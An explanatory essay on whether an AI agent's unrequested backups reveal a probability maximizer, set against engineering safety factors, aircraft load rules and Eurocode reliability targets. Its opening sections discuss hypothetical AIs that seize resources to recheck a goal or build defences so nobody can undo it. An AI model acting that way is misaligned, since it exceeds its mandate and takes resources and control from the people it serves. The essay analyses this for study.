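# Engineering safety factors and redundancy as a benchmark for judging caution in AI agents

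## Why extra backups are taken as a sign of a maximizer

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal it has been given. Suppose a firm asks an agent to move an archive of customer records to a new server, so that staff can open the archive when they next need it. The agent copies the files, compares the copy with the original and finds no difference. It now estimates a 99.9% chance that staff will be able to open the archive. The agent then makes another copy on a second machine, though nobody asked for one.

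Engineers call that second copy redundancy, which means extra components, copies or checks that a system does not need if everything works. They can also make a part stronger than its job requires, and they measure the surplus with a safety factor, the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load they expect it to bear. A beam that can carry three tonnes and will have to carry one has a safety factor of three. Several writers on the risks of advanced AI have given a reason to be warier of the extra copy of the archive, which most people would see as ordinary good practice. They argue that an agent of one particular kind would make that copy, then another, and would never have a reason to stop.

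### Four kinds of agent

What the agent does after the second copy depends on how it chooses, as some invented numbers help to show. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning out unreadable, the copies fail independently (real backups often do not), losing the archive would cost the firm $100,000, and a copy costs $1. The expected loss is the chance of losing the archive multiplied by $100,000.

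| Copies | Chance that all of them fail | Expected loss | Expected loss that the latest copy prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | $0.10 | $99.90 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | $0.0001 | about $0.10 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | $0.0000001 | about $0.0001 |

A success-probability maximizer ranks actions only by how likely they are to achieve its goal and ignores their cost. It therefore prefers three copies to two and four to three, because each additional copy in the table lowers the chance of failure.

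An agent that weighs costs adds a precaution only while the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. It pays a dollar for the second copy, which prevents almost a hundred dollars of expected loss, but not for the third, which prevents ten cents.

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold, here a stated probability of success. If the firm sets the threshold at 99.99%, one copy does not reach it but two do, so the satisficer doesn't need a third. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* introduces the SatisfIA project, which is trying to design agents roughly like this, whose goals are constraints to meet instead of a quantity to maximize.

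A rule-follower takes the precautions that an accepted standard requires and then stops. If the firm's policy calls for two copies, the agent makes two and doesn't need to calculate any probabilities.

Cost-weighing agents, satisficers and rule-followers can all have a stopping point, a level of precaution beyond which they add no more. Any of the three can be called a "prudent agent". The claim that a success-probability maximizer has no stopping point is less obvious than the table suggests, and it needs an argument.

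### Why a maximizer would not stop

The archive goal has a ceiling, unlike an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible, so a maximizer might seem unlikely to cause trouble when pursuing it. The agent scores 1 if staff can open the archive and 0 if they cannot, so ten readable copies score no better than one.

Capping the score at 1 does not limit how far the agent will go, because it has to choose before it knows the outcome. If *p* is the probability that the goal comes true, the expected score is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is just *p*. An agent that maximizes its expected score therefore maximizes the probability of achieving the goal, which can always go a little higher as long as it is below 1. *Mild optimization*, a LessWrong page that first appeared on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car has been painted pink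 and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car ranks above one with a probability of 0.999. If converting all the matter within reach into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan ranks above the others.

Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), using the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version, Mickey gives the broom a score for a full cauldron and a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. The score is bounded, and the broom earns nothing extra for each bucket. Yet if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources lying around, it will look for ways to use them to raise that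 probability. Soares attributes the problem to the instruction to maximize an expectation, which turns a modest goal into an open-ended one. The broom doesn't have to be a perfect optimizer either. Soares calls its search "sorta-argmax" because it only has to find actions that score well in the time available.

The argument also needs the probability to stay below 1 after the agent has done its work. The best-known statement of this point is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers a programmer who tries to tame a paperclip-making AI by giving it a definite target of one million clips. In a passage that John Danaher quotes in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom answers that a sensible Bayesian agent, one that updates its probabilities on evidence, never gives exactly zero probability to the hypothesis that it has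 failed. The agent knows how many clips exist only through its senses and memory, either of which could be wrong. So it makes more clips in case the count was short, and it might also build a very large computer to think through the obscure ways in which it could have failed. *Superintelligence 12*, a LessWrong reading-group summary of the same chapter, uses a target of ten paperclips, and the reasoning is the same.

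A miscount is only one source of doubt. In Soares's example, the broom fetches more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, which is about artificial general intelligence that carries out limited tasks for its users, includes an agent that must paint all cars pink. It paints everything in the world pink to avoid missing anything that might count as a car. An agent may also doubt that its result will last. On the page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that cares only that one particular car is red. They expect it to spend energy making extra sure that the car is red, and then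 to build defences around the car so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

Of these cases, the red car is the most like the archive. Comparing the files a second time would be like recounting the paperclips, because it reduces doubt about what the agent has already done. A backup on another machine is more like the defences, because it protects a success the agent may already have achieved. The distinction does not matter to a success-probability maximizer, because both raise *p*.

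The last requirement is that the agent has resources to use. According to LessWrong's page on mild optimization, an agent will use up all the available energy if, for every outcome it can reach, there is one it prefers that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). In the archive example, the agent would keep copying until it ran out of disks, or until some other precaution offered a bigger gain in *p* for the same disk. Scarcity makes such an agent choose among precautions and eventually halts it, but the agent has no stopping point of its own and would make another copy if given another disk.

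### What the argument assumes

The argument is a deduction about an idealized agent, and whether it holds depends on its assumptions. Its proponents offer no experiments to support it here.

Bostrom writes that the AI has no reason to stop unless its motivation system is "of a special kind" or its final goal penalizes strategies with excessively wide effects on the world. A cost-weighing agent falls under this exception, since its costs count against every further precaution. Soares makes a similar point about Mickey's program, which went wrong partly because the score left out the other things Mickey cares about, presumably including keeping the workshop from flooding. Soares adds that for such a task people want a system that does not "try too hard" even when it has plenty of resources to devote to it.

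The Effective Altruism Forum post *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* calls the endless recounting the "over-verification problem" and argues that a deadline can remove it. A superintelligence told to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fetch the milk and might then turn the planet into computing machinery to confirm that it had. If it is told to deliver the milk in the next ten minutes, it has either succeeded or failed when the ten minutes end. This seems right, because recounting the paperclips is useful to the agent only if it can make more when the count is short. Once a deadline has passed, no action can raise the probability of success. The archive goal has no such deadline, because staff may need the records at any time, and most goals that call for backups are like that.

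The same post also considers goals that repeat, such as making ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the earth's resources to check this year's count could provoke human resistance, which would put next year's clips at risk, and after thousands of recounts that risk is surely larger than the chance of a miscount. So the assumption that a spare resource can always raise *p* may fail when the precaution is conspicuous enough to invite interference. It seems less likely to fail when the precaution uses few resources and provokes nobody, such as keeping one more copy of an archive.

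The post argues that people don't behave like the broom because they have several aims, and endless checking on one would get in the way of the others. Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson from having many aims. They point out that a human preference for oxygen is satiable. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anybody stockpiles canisters at home. Adding one insatiable preference, however, makes the whole set insatiable. In their view, an aim that the agent is never certain of having achieved would be enough for it to prefer that the universe's resources go into raising its confidence by tiny increments.

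The two positions are more compatible than they look. Competing aims explain why an agent stops checking one particular thing, since at some point its time or money does more good elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that the agent will never stop spending altogether, and competing aims do not rule this out. The first point is more relevant to what a backup reveals, because each added precaution takes time or money from the agent's other aims, and to that extent the agent behaves like a cost-weighing agent.

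Critics have mostly objected to the power that these stories give the AI. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis sums up the million-paperclip case: the machine makes its million and then exhausts the resources of the universe "checking and double checking that it counted correctly". Davis objects that Bostrom treats great intelligence as if it brought near-omnipotence, and says that nobody should write a program that thinks it has a blank check to spend the world's resources on any purpose. He doubts that a machine could get hold of so much, and his advice amounts to limiting what it may spend. Neither point answers the reasoning about 0.999 and 0.9999, because an agent with a small budget and no other limit would still spend all of it on backups.

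A simpler-looking repair is to let the agent be content once it is 95% sure of success. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way humans would find intuitive. In an example from the page on mild optimization, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of producing a pink car also clears a threshold of 0.95, so the threshold allows the agent to stop but does not require it to. Likewise, the satisficer in the archive example does not need a third copy, but its rule allows one. Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of the exchange, because it is hard to say which far-fetched possibilities should count for a very advanced AI. It is also disputed whether a satisficer would remain one as it became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Can we just make it lazy?* that it would not be stable.

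### The forward claim and the reverse inference

All of these arguments go from an agent's known goal and decision rule to a prediction of what it will do. Their conclusion, which can be called the forward claim, is that a success-probability maximizer will keep adding redundancy if it has spare resources and an available action that raises its chance of success.

An observer of a real AI agent is usually in the opposite position. Mickey could in principle read the broom's program, but the goals of a system that learned its behaviour from training are not written down anywhere for its operators to look up. Even a known goal might not settle the matter, because, as Soares notes, a system whose overall goal is limited can contain subprocesses that maximize something, such as memory efficiency. The firm in the archive example does have a log that records a backup nobody asked for. Somebody who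 knows the story of the broom may then make the reverse inference that, because a maximizer would have made this backup, the agent is a maximizer.

Even if maximizers add redundancy, the inference that an agent adding redundancy is a maximizer needs separate support, because cost-weighing agents, satisficers and rule-followers may add it too. The strong form of this inference treats added redundancy as proof that the agent is a maximizer. The weaker form treats it as evidence that makes this more likely, by an amount that depends on how often other kinds of agents would do the same thing in the same circumstances. It may also matter whether the log shows a single extra copy or a series that grows every time a disk becomes free.

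Engineers are a useful comparison because they routinely add redundancy and then stop. They give an airliner more than one engine, but not twenty. They design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect, though they could make it stronger still. In both cases they accept some chance of failure. They also record why they stopped where they did, in budgets, codes of practice and law, so an observer studying caution that has a stopping point can compare what engineers build with the reasons they give for it.

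## What a safety factor is and what it protects against

A safety factor is strength divided by expected load. It is the easiest to quantify of the ways engineers add a limited amount of caution. Suppose a steel hanger, a rod that holds a water pipe up from a ceiling, carries 10 kilonewtons (kN) and would break at 30 kN, about the weight of three tonnes. Its safety factor is 30 ÷ 10, or 3.

A safety margin expresses the same surplus as a difference, here 20 kN. A hanger that breaks at 120 kN and carries 100 kN has the same margin, but its factor is only 1.2, and it would break if the load were a quarter heavier than expected. Margins suit cases where an absolute amount matters more than a proportion, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight, an example the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives in *Safe Design* (2006).

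The surplus is there in case the expected load or strength is wrong. For example, somebody might hang a smaller second pipe from the rod, raising the load by half, and the steel might be a fifth weaker than its supplier promised.

| Situation | Strength (kN) | Load (kN) | Factor left | Margin left (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 30 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Overload only | 30 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
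| Weak steel only | 24 | 10 | 2.4 | 14 |
| Both | 24 | 15 | 1.6 | 9 |

The hanger holds even with both faults, and the designer did not have to foresee either. If the load had doubled and the steel had lost a third of its strength, the load and the strength would both be 20 kN, leaving no margin.

Many modern codes replace the single number with separate multipliers for loads and materials, called partial factors. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a simplified version of the rule:

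S × γ<sub>S</sub> ≤ R ÷ γ<sub>R</sub>

Here S is the load, R is the strength, and each γ is a number no smaller than 1. To be cautious, designers usually enter a load that only 5% of loads exceed and a strength that only 5% of specimens fall below, instead of averages. If these values are 10 kN and 30 kN for the hanger, and an invented code sets the factors at 1.5 for the load and 1.25 for the steel, the hanger passes because the factored load of 15 kN is less than the factored strength of 24 kN. It would still pass with any load up to 16 kN. Using separate factors lets code writers require more caution for an unpredictable load than for a well-tested steel. They can also raise a factor for structures that people will be in or near.

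### What the surplus is for

People probably built houses and tools stronger than necessary long before anyone put a number on the extra strength. According to Hansson, the earliest use of the term "safety factor" in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from an 1858 engineering manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to hold about five times his own weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of the practice in the US Air Force, quotes the letter.

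Hansson takes from standard accounts of structural mechanics a list of five things that a safety factor has to compensate for:

1. loads higher than anyone foresaw
2. material worse than anyone foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the thing fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for instance in the design

The overloaded hanger with weak steel illustrates the first two. Engineers can often describe these with probability distributions, because they can weigh pipes and test steel. But they have little data on the extremes. They often cannot determine from tests which standard statistical curve a material's strength follows, and two curves that nearly coincide for ordinary specimens can differ greatly for the rare weak ones, which are the ones that break.

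The other three sources are errors in the engineer's own theory or in its use, and the difficulty is worse for these. Nobody has a record of how often an unknown failure mechanism occurs. Past design errors are recorded, but the record is little help in judging whether a particular calculation contains one. If the designer of the hanger misplaces a decimal point and then calculates a one-in-a-million chance of failure, that figure includes the mistake too. Hansson doubts that a calculation can be accurately adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong. A larger safety factor still helps, because a rod with spare strength may hold regardless of what went wrong.

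Some engineers would reject much of this list. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen say that the factor of 1.5 applied to aircraft covers accidental loads above the limit load (the largest load that designers plan for in service), the excessive bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the stress calculation assumed but still within tolerance. They say that it does not cover faulty analysis, poor design, variation in materials or bad manufacture, and they call it "serendipitous" if the extra strength happens to save an aircraft with misdrilled holes. Aerospace engineers deal with variation in materials separately, by starting from strength values with a stated statistical basis and then applying the factor.

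People disagree partly about what a designer may rely on the factor to cover. A designer who relies on it to cover careless analysis has used up the surplus strength before the aircraft flies. But engineers have not always separated errors in analysis from the other things the factor covers. Muller and Schmid report that in 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Army's aircraft engineering centre, seriously considered lowering the 1.5 factor. He dropped the idea after someone explained that it allowed for many uncertainties, including metal fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis.

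### Would probabilities do the job better?

If a safety factor makes up for missing knowledge, better knowledge might make it unnecessary. In probabilistic design, engineers describe loads and strengths as ranges with probabilities and aim for an acceptably small chance of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that the probability of failure should replace the conventional factor, because no single value of the factor has engineering significance in itself.

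A simple illustrative model from Zipay and colleagues gives this objection some support. They assume that loads follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that every aircraft breaks at exactly the limit load times the safety factor. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5, and a load exceeds it about three times in a million. If the limit load is only two standard deviations from the mean, the same factor puts the breaking point at 3, and a load exceeds it more than once in a thousand. One design can therefore be about 400 times as likely to fail as another with the same safety factor.

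Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Engineers can use probabilities to decide which hazards to tackle first and to estimate how much a safety measure achieves. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for engineers to calculate an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

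An engineer can assign a probability to an unknown failure mechanism, but it would be a guess about the extent of the engineer's own ignorance. A design based on that guess seems no better founded than one based on a safety factor of 3, so Doorn and Hansson have the better practical argument. Vrouwenvelder may still be right about the principle. In *Reliability based structural design* (2014), he holds that the Bayesian approach, which allows probabilities to express judgement as well as data, should in principle handle every uncertainty involved, though he adds that engineers in practice still use other safety concepts.

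In *Safe Design*, Hansson describes a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. An agent that weighed costs and took the analysis at face value would leave them off.

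Hansson's reasoning sets no limit on how many precautions to add, however. The lifeboats might leak, and the estimate of how often they leak might also be wrong. Bostrom's paperclip maker has much the same problem, since it can never be certain of its count and so keeps making clips. Engineers have the same doubt, but a safety factor lets them deal with it once, using a number that they or their predecessors have already settled.

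### How aircraft came to have a factor of 1.5

US airworthiness regulations require designers of large aircraft to multiply the limit loads by 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. In the 1920s, American designers instead used a single ultimate load, which the structure had to survive and which they generally assumed was twice the load an aircraft would probably meet. No rule kept pilots below half the ultimate load. Muller and Schmid describe a 1924 flight in which James Doolittle reached a load of 7.8 times the aircraft's weight in a pursuit plane designed for 8.5 times its weight.

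Around 1930 the Air Corps asked for load measurements on another pursuit plane, the PW-9. The measured forces on its tail reached about two-thirds of the design values. One report considered 2.0 the proper safety factor, which allows only half the design values, so it recommended higher design loads. A second report on the same measurements used a factor of 1.5, which allows exactly two-thirds. It justified the 50% surplus partly by a "general lack of knowledge of loads". Muller and Schmid observe that nobody could have defended either number statistically.

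The Air Corps chose the lower number because aircraft were already flying with it. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps's structural specification of 1936, recalled that pilots were reaching two-thirds or more of the ultimate load without damaging the structures. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in March 1934, and the civil rules followed that year. Epstein later said the figure came from an opinion about what was representative of service flying. A popular story traces it to a new aluminium alloy whose breaking strength was about 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently. Both histories reject this, because the Air Corps had already chosen the number, and the alloy then in general use would have given about 1.7.

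The Air Corps also decided how large a load the factor should multiply. Designing for the most violent manoeuvres on record would have required an ultimate load of 15.75 times the aircraft's weight. Air Corps engineers judged that the added strength was not worth the extra weight and lost performance, and accepted the principle that an aircraft need not be strong enough for the highest recorded load.

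The required factor is still 1.5, although some aircraft have since met loads beyond what it covers. Zipay and colleagues list several airliners that broke up in the air, including a Boeing 720 that flew into a severe thunderstorm over Florida in 1963. They also describe a Boeing 727 that lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds in 1979 and was substantially damaged, but landed with everyone alive.

The factor has lasted partly because cutting it would save less than people expect. Zipay and colleagues estimate that a factor of 1.4 would cut the weight of an aircraft's structure by 4%, and a factor of 1.25 would cut it by 10.5%, while leaving more kinds of overload uncovered. A single figure also lets engineers hold different types of aircraft to the same standard. Muller and Schmid found that some engineers questioned the factor but still wanted to avoid any change that might weaken confidence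 in future designs. It is also hard to prove that a factor is too generous. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that most structures on the ground never collapse, so engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength those structures have.

### The same reasoning in other fields

Spacecraft designers have a stronger reason to save weight and commonly use 1.4. According to Zipay and colleagues, the figure came from a study of boosters for the X-20, a planned Air Force spaceplane, and engineers made up for the lower factor with other safeguards, such as updating the steering software on launch day to limit the loads on the rocket. In the 1990s a working group from all the NASA centres agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures, crewed or not, because going lower would not save enough weight to justify the risk. NASA revalidated the resulting standard, *Structural Design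 and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware*, in 2022. Missiles use 1.25, which Muller and Schmid attribute to a "philosophical trial and error process".

Toxicologists use much larger factors because they usually cannot test a harmful dose on people. According to Clausen and Cantwell, toxicologists usually start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. They commonly divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 to protect groups such as pregnant women. They may divide again if the animal studies were short or left out some kinds of harm.

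These factors can also be too small. In an invented example, Clausen and Cantwell suppose that rats show no harm at 4 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 10 for the difference between species makes anything below 0.4 mg acceptable for people. Their statistical analysis of the same imaginary studies, which allows for errors in both the rat data and the comparison with humans, puts the highest harmless dose for people between about 0.15 and 33 mg. A dose of 0.3 mg therefore passes the rule but might be harmful according to the statistical analysis.

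### A rule for when to stop

Clausen and Cantwell ask what kind of reasoning a safety factor involves, starting with the common rule that drivers should stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who has counted three seconds relaxes and attends to the road. Four seconds would be safer, but a driver following the rule does not have to consider it.

The three-second rule reflects rough judgements about braking, reaction times and the value of arriving sooner, although nobody derived it by calculating the best possible gap. Two seconds would probably leave too little time for drivers with slow reactions, four would add safety that drivers do not need, and 2.9999 would be too precise to use. Clausen and Cantwell say that the rule satisfices with respect to safety. They treat safety factors in the same way, as methods for making a decision rather than definitions of the best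 one. Someone who uses a safety factor saves time and attention, and accepts that the number may need to change when more is known.

The Air Corps engineers who set the factor of 1.5 weighed strength against weight and performance. A designer who now multiplies a load by 1.5 is following a rule and does not have to repeat that work. Clausen and Cantwell cite a textbook on structural reliability that calls a structure "just sufficiently safe" if it exactly meets its design values. On that view, no one can reasonably require it to be stronger.

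A safety factor is a minimum, so the designer of the hanger could choose a thicker rod. In aerospace, weight and cost discourage going above the minimum. Zipay and colleagues want engineers to stop adding arbitrary "uncertainty factors" on top of the standard one, because weight added early in a design is very hard to remove. They put the budget for removing it at $10,000 a pound on Apollo and $50,000 a pound on the Space Shuttle.

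## How engineers set an acceptable probability of failure

A designer who multiplies a load by 1.5 doesn't need to know how likely the structure is to fail, but the committees that write building codes do consider it. Codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970, and researchers worked on the idea for about fifteen years before code writers adopted it (Vrouwenvelder, 2023, *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*). Code writers now usually sort structures by how much harm a failure would do, choose a minimum reliability for each class, and convert it into the partial factors that designers apply, as Vrouwenvelder describes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*. They can state that minimum as a target failure probability, the chance of failure that a standard accepts over a stated period.

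### The reliability index

Target failure probabilities are small numbers with many zeros, so engineers usually restate them on the scale of the normal distribution. The result is the reliability index, β (beta):

β = −Φ<sup>−1</sup>(P<sub>f</sub>)

P<sub>f</sub> is the failure probability. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts that share back to the point. About 1 in 44 values on a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a failure probability of 1 in 44 corresponds to a reliability index of 2, and a higher index means a safer design.

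Suppose the steel hanger with a safety factor of 3 has an average strength of 30 kN and an average load of 10 kN. Strength and load vary independently along bell curves, with standard deviations of 3 kN and 4 kN. The margin between them averages 20 kN, with a standard deviation of 5 kN (the square root of 3² + 4²). The hanger breaks when the margin drops below zero, which is four standard deviations below its average, so the index is 4 and the failure probability is about 3 in 100,000. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the safety factor would still be 3, but the index would be 2 and the failure probability would be about 1 in 44.

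Vrouwenvelder's rule of thumb is that the failure probability is roughly 10<sup>−β</sup> for reliability indices β from 1 to 4. This is good enough for a first estimate, but at β = 3.8, for example, it overstates the probability by a factor of about two.

### The European targets

EN 1990 is the European standard that sets the basis for the other Eurocodes, the common European rules for designing structures. *Economically Optimum Structural Design*, by Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora, reports that the standard's recommended reliability targets depend on the consequences of failure. The failure probabilities below follow from the definition of the reliability index.

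| Consequences of failure | Examples | β over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | β over 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Agricultural buildings | 3.3 | about 5 in 10,000 | 4.2 |
| Medium | Homes and offices | 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 | 4.7 |
| High | Bridges, public buildings | 4.3 | about 9 in a million | 5.2 |

Raising the index by 0.5 here divides the failure probability by about seven or eight. The one-year index is higher because less can go wrong in a year. An index of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million per year, and over fifty years that adds up to roughly the 7 in 100,000 in the middle row.

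These calculated probabilities leave some failures out. If builders made 100,000 office beams exactly to the middle target, engineers would expect about seven to fail within fifty years, provided nobody made a serious mistake. The latest edition of EN 1990 makes no allowance for gross human error and relies on checking and inspection to deal with it. The actual rate of collapse could therefore be well above the target.

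European countries are moving to a second generation of Eurocodes. Paolo Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for EN 1990, still presents the middle target of 3.8 as the central reference value in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025). National authorities decide which level applies in their country. The new edition adds one consequence class below the existing three and one above them. It also lists public aversion to failure, whether a failure would come with a warning, and the expense of reducing the risk as factors to consider when choosing a level. In Britain the first generation still applies and is due to be withdrawn on 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocode* (2023).

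Designs also meet a code's target only on average. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (2023), Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen calculated the reliability index for 810 design cases in steel, concrete, timber and other materials under various loads. The weighted average was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of the draft rules' three formulas for combining loads they used. Even with the formula that came closest to the target of 3.8, individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, and a structure at the bottom of that range is over 2,000 times as likely to fail as one at the top. The calculations depend on many assumptions, and Köhler and colleagues note that nobody has reported higher failure rates in about twenty years of using these formulas.

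### The target falls when safety is expensive

The EN 1990 table varies only with the consequences of failure. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists in structural reliability, also takes into account what it costs to make the structure safer. This is the table of yearly targets in JCSS's *Target Reliability*, with the approximate failure probabilities in brackets:

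| Relative cost of added safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

For a building whose failure would have moderate consequences, such as an office block, the JCSS accepts a yearly failure probability of 5 in a million if extra safety is cheap. If extra safety is expensive, it accepts 5 in 10,000 for the same class of harm, a probability a hundred times higher.

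The notes to the table explain when this happens. Earthquake loads are so uncertain that high reliability would be prohibitively expensive, so the target is lower. The JCSS also recommends lower targets for existing structures, because strengthening a building usually costs more than designing the same strength into a new one. It allows lower targets for structures that will stand for less than about ten years. It recommends a higher class where loads and strengths vary so little that designers can reach it with hardly any effort.

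If a failure would cost more than about nine times as much as the construction, and the absolute loss is also large, the JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

The two tables also recommend different values. For an ordinary office building, EN 1990 gives a yearly index of 4.7 and the JCSS gives 4.2, which allows about ten times the failure probability. Holicky and colleagues complain that national and international documents are inconsistent in both the values they recommend and the criteria for choosing between them. The JCSS values come from the work of the German engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz, who imagined an owner rebuilding the same structure every time it failed, forever, and worked out which yearly failure probability would cost that owner least.

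### Deriving the target from costs

Vrouwenvelder gives a simplified version of this kind of calculation. Suppose a designer can add strength in any amount *X*, at a cost of C<sub>1</sub> per unit, to a structure whose other costs are C<sub>0</sub>. A failure would cost C<sub>f</sub>, and the designer counts *n* years of possible failures. The total expected cost is

C = C<sub>0</sub> + C<sub>1</sub>X + n C<sub>f</sub> P<sub>f</sub>

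Assume also that every extra unit of strength divides the yearly failure probability by the same number, so that P<sub>f</sub> = e<sup>−X/a</sup>. The constant *a* is the amount of strength that divides the probability by *e*, or about 2.7. One more small unit of strength raises the building cost at the rate C<sub>1</sub> and lowers the expected loss at the rate n C<sub>f</sub> P<sub>f</sub> ÷ a. The total is lowest where these two are equal, which gives

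P<sub>f</sub> = a C<sub>1</sub> ÷ (n C<sub>f</sub>)

The best failure probability is proportional to the cost of adding strength and inversely proportional to the loss a failure would cause. The JCSS table follows the same pattern.

In an invented example, each unit of strength costs $10,000 and cuts the failure probability tenfold, a failure costs $50 million, and there is only one period, so *n* is 1.

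| Units of strength | Cost of strength | Failure probability | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | 1 in 100 | $500,000 | $520,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $50,500 |
| 6 | $60,000 | 1 in a million | $50 | $60,050 |

The fourth unit pays for itself, but the fifth costs $10,000 and prevents only $4,500 of expected loss. The designer can also buy part of a unit, so the formula gives a more exact answer. A tenfold cut per unit makes *a* equal to 1 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.434, and the best failure probability is 0.434 × 10,000 ÷ 50,000,000, or about 8.7 in 100,000. Reaching it takes 4.06 units. At that point, another hundredth of a unit would cost $100 and prevent about $99 of expected loss. The corresponding reliability index is about 3.75, which is close to the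 middle Eurocode target only because of the numbers chosen.

If strength becomes ten times cheaper, the best failure probability falls tenfold, to 8.7 in a million, and the designer buys 5.06 units of strength. The price has to fall by another factor of ten to justify buying one more unit. Raising the cost of failure tenfold has the same effect on the target. The formula gives a probability of exactly zero only if strength is free or the loss is infinite.

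The expected loss remaining at the best point is a × C<sub>1</sub>, about $4,300 here, regardless of how much a failure costs. A designer facing a $500 million loss would buy one more unit, making failure ten times less likely, and would still have an expected loss of about $4,300.

By minimizing total cost, this engineer also maximizes value net of cost, since the building's benefits are the same whatever its strength. The resulting structure still has an 8.7 in 100,000 chance of failing, which the engineer knows about and could reduce. An agent that maximized only the probability of success would, at the same prices, buy the fifth unit, the sixth and every other unit it could afford, because cost doesn't count in its score. Real engineers may not reason this way, but the calculation shows that an agent can be an uncompromising maximizer and still have a stopping point.

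### What the calculation needs in practice

Holicky and colleagues work through a realistic example, the roof over the stands of an open stadium for 4,000 people. Forty steel cantilevers hold up the roof, and the main danger is heavy snow. They put the roof's construction cost at €1 million. The cost of a partial collapse is much harder to estimate because it includes demolition, cancelled events and, above all, deaths and injuries.

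If the structure collapses during an event, up to 500 people might be under the part that falls. But heavy snow comes in winter, when the stadium holds events for only about three hours a fortnight and is on average half full. Combining these figures gives between 0.03 and 1.7 expected deaths per collapse. Holicky and colleagues value each death at €2 million and double the total to cover injuries. The resulting cost of failure is between about €0.6 million and €7.5 million.

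The best reliability index over fifty years is between 3.3 and 3.7, lower than the 4.3 that EN 1990 recommends for buildings with high failure consequences. If the whole roof collapsed, the cost could reach €28 million, which would raise the best index to 4.0. Holicky and colleagues conclude that even large uncertainty about the cost of failure hardly affects the target. The index does change little, but raising it from 3.3 to 4.0 lowers the probability of failure about fifteen times, from about 5 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100,000, and that difference may matter to the people under the roof.

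### Limits where lives are at stake

The stadium calculation converts deaths into euros and adds them to the cost of demolition. Many people object to this, including some who do the calculations. The JCSS accepts that optimization works mainly when economic losses dominate, and that the best level of reliability becomes controversial once a failure is likely to kill people. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues point out in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* (2019) that the JCSS targets come from monetary optimization and so do not guarantee an acceptable level of safety for the people inside.

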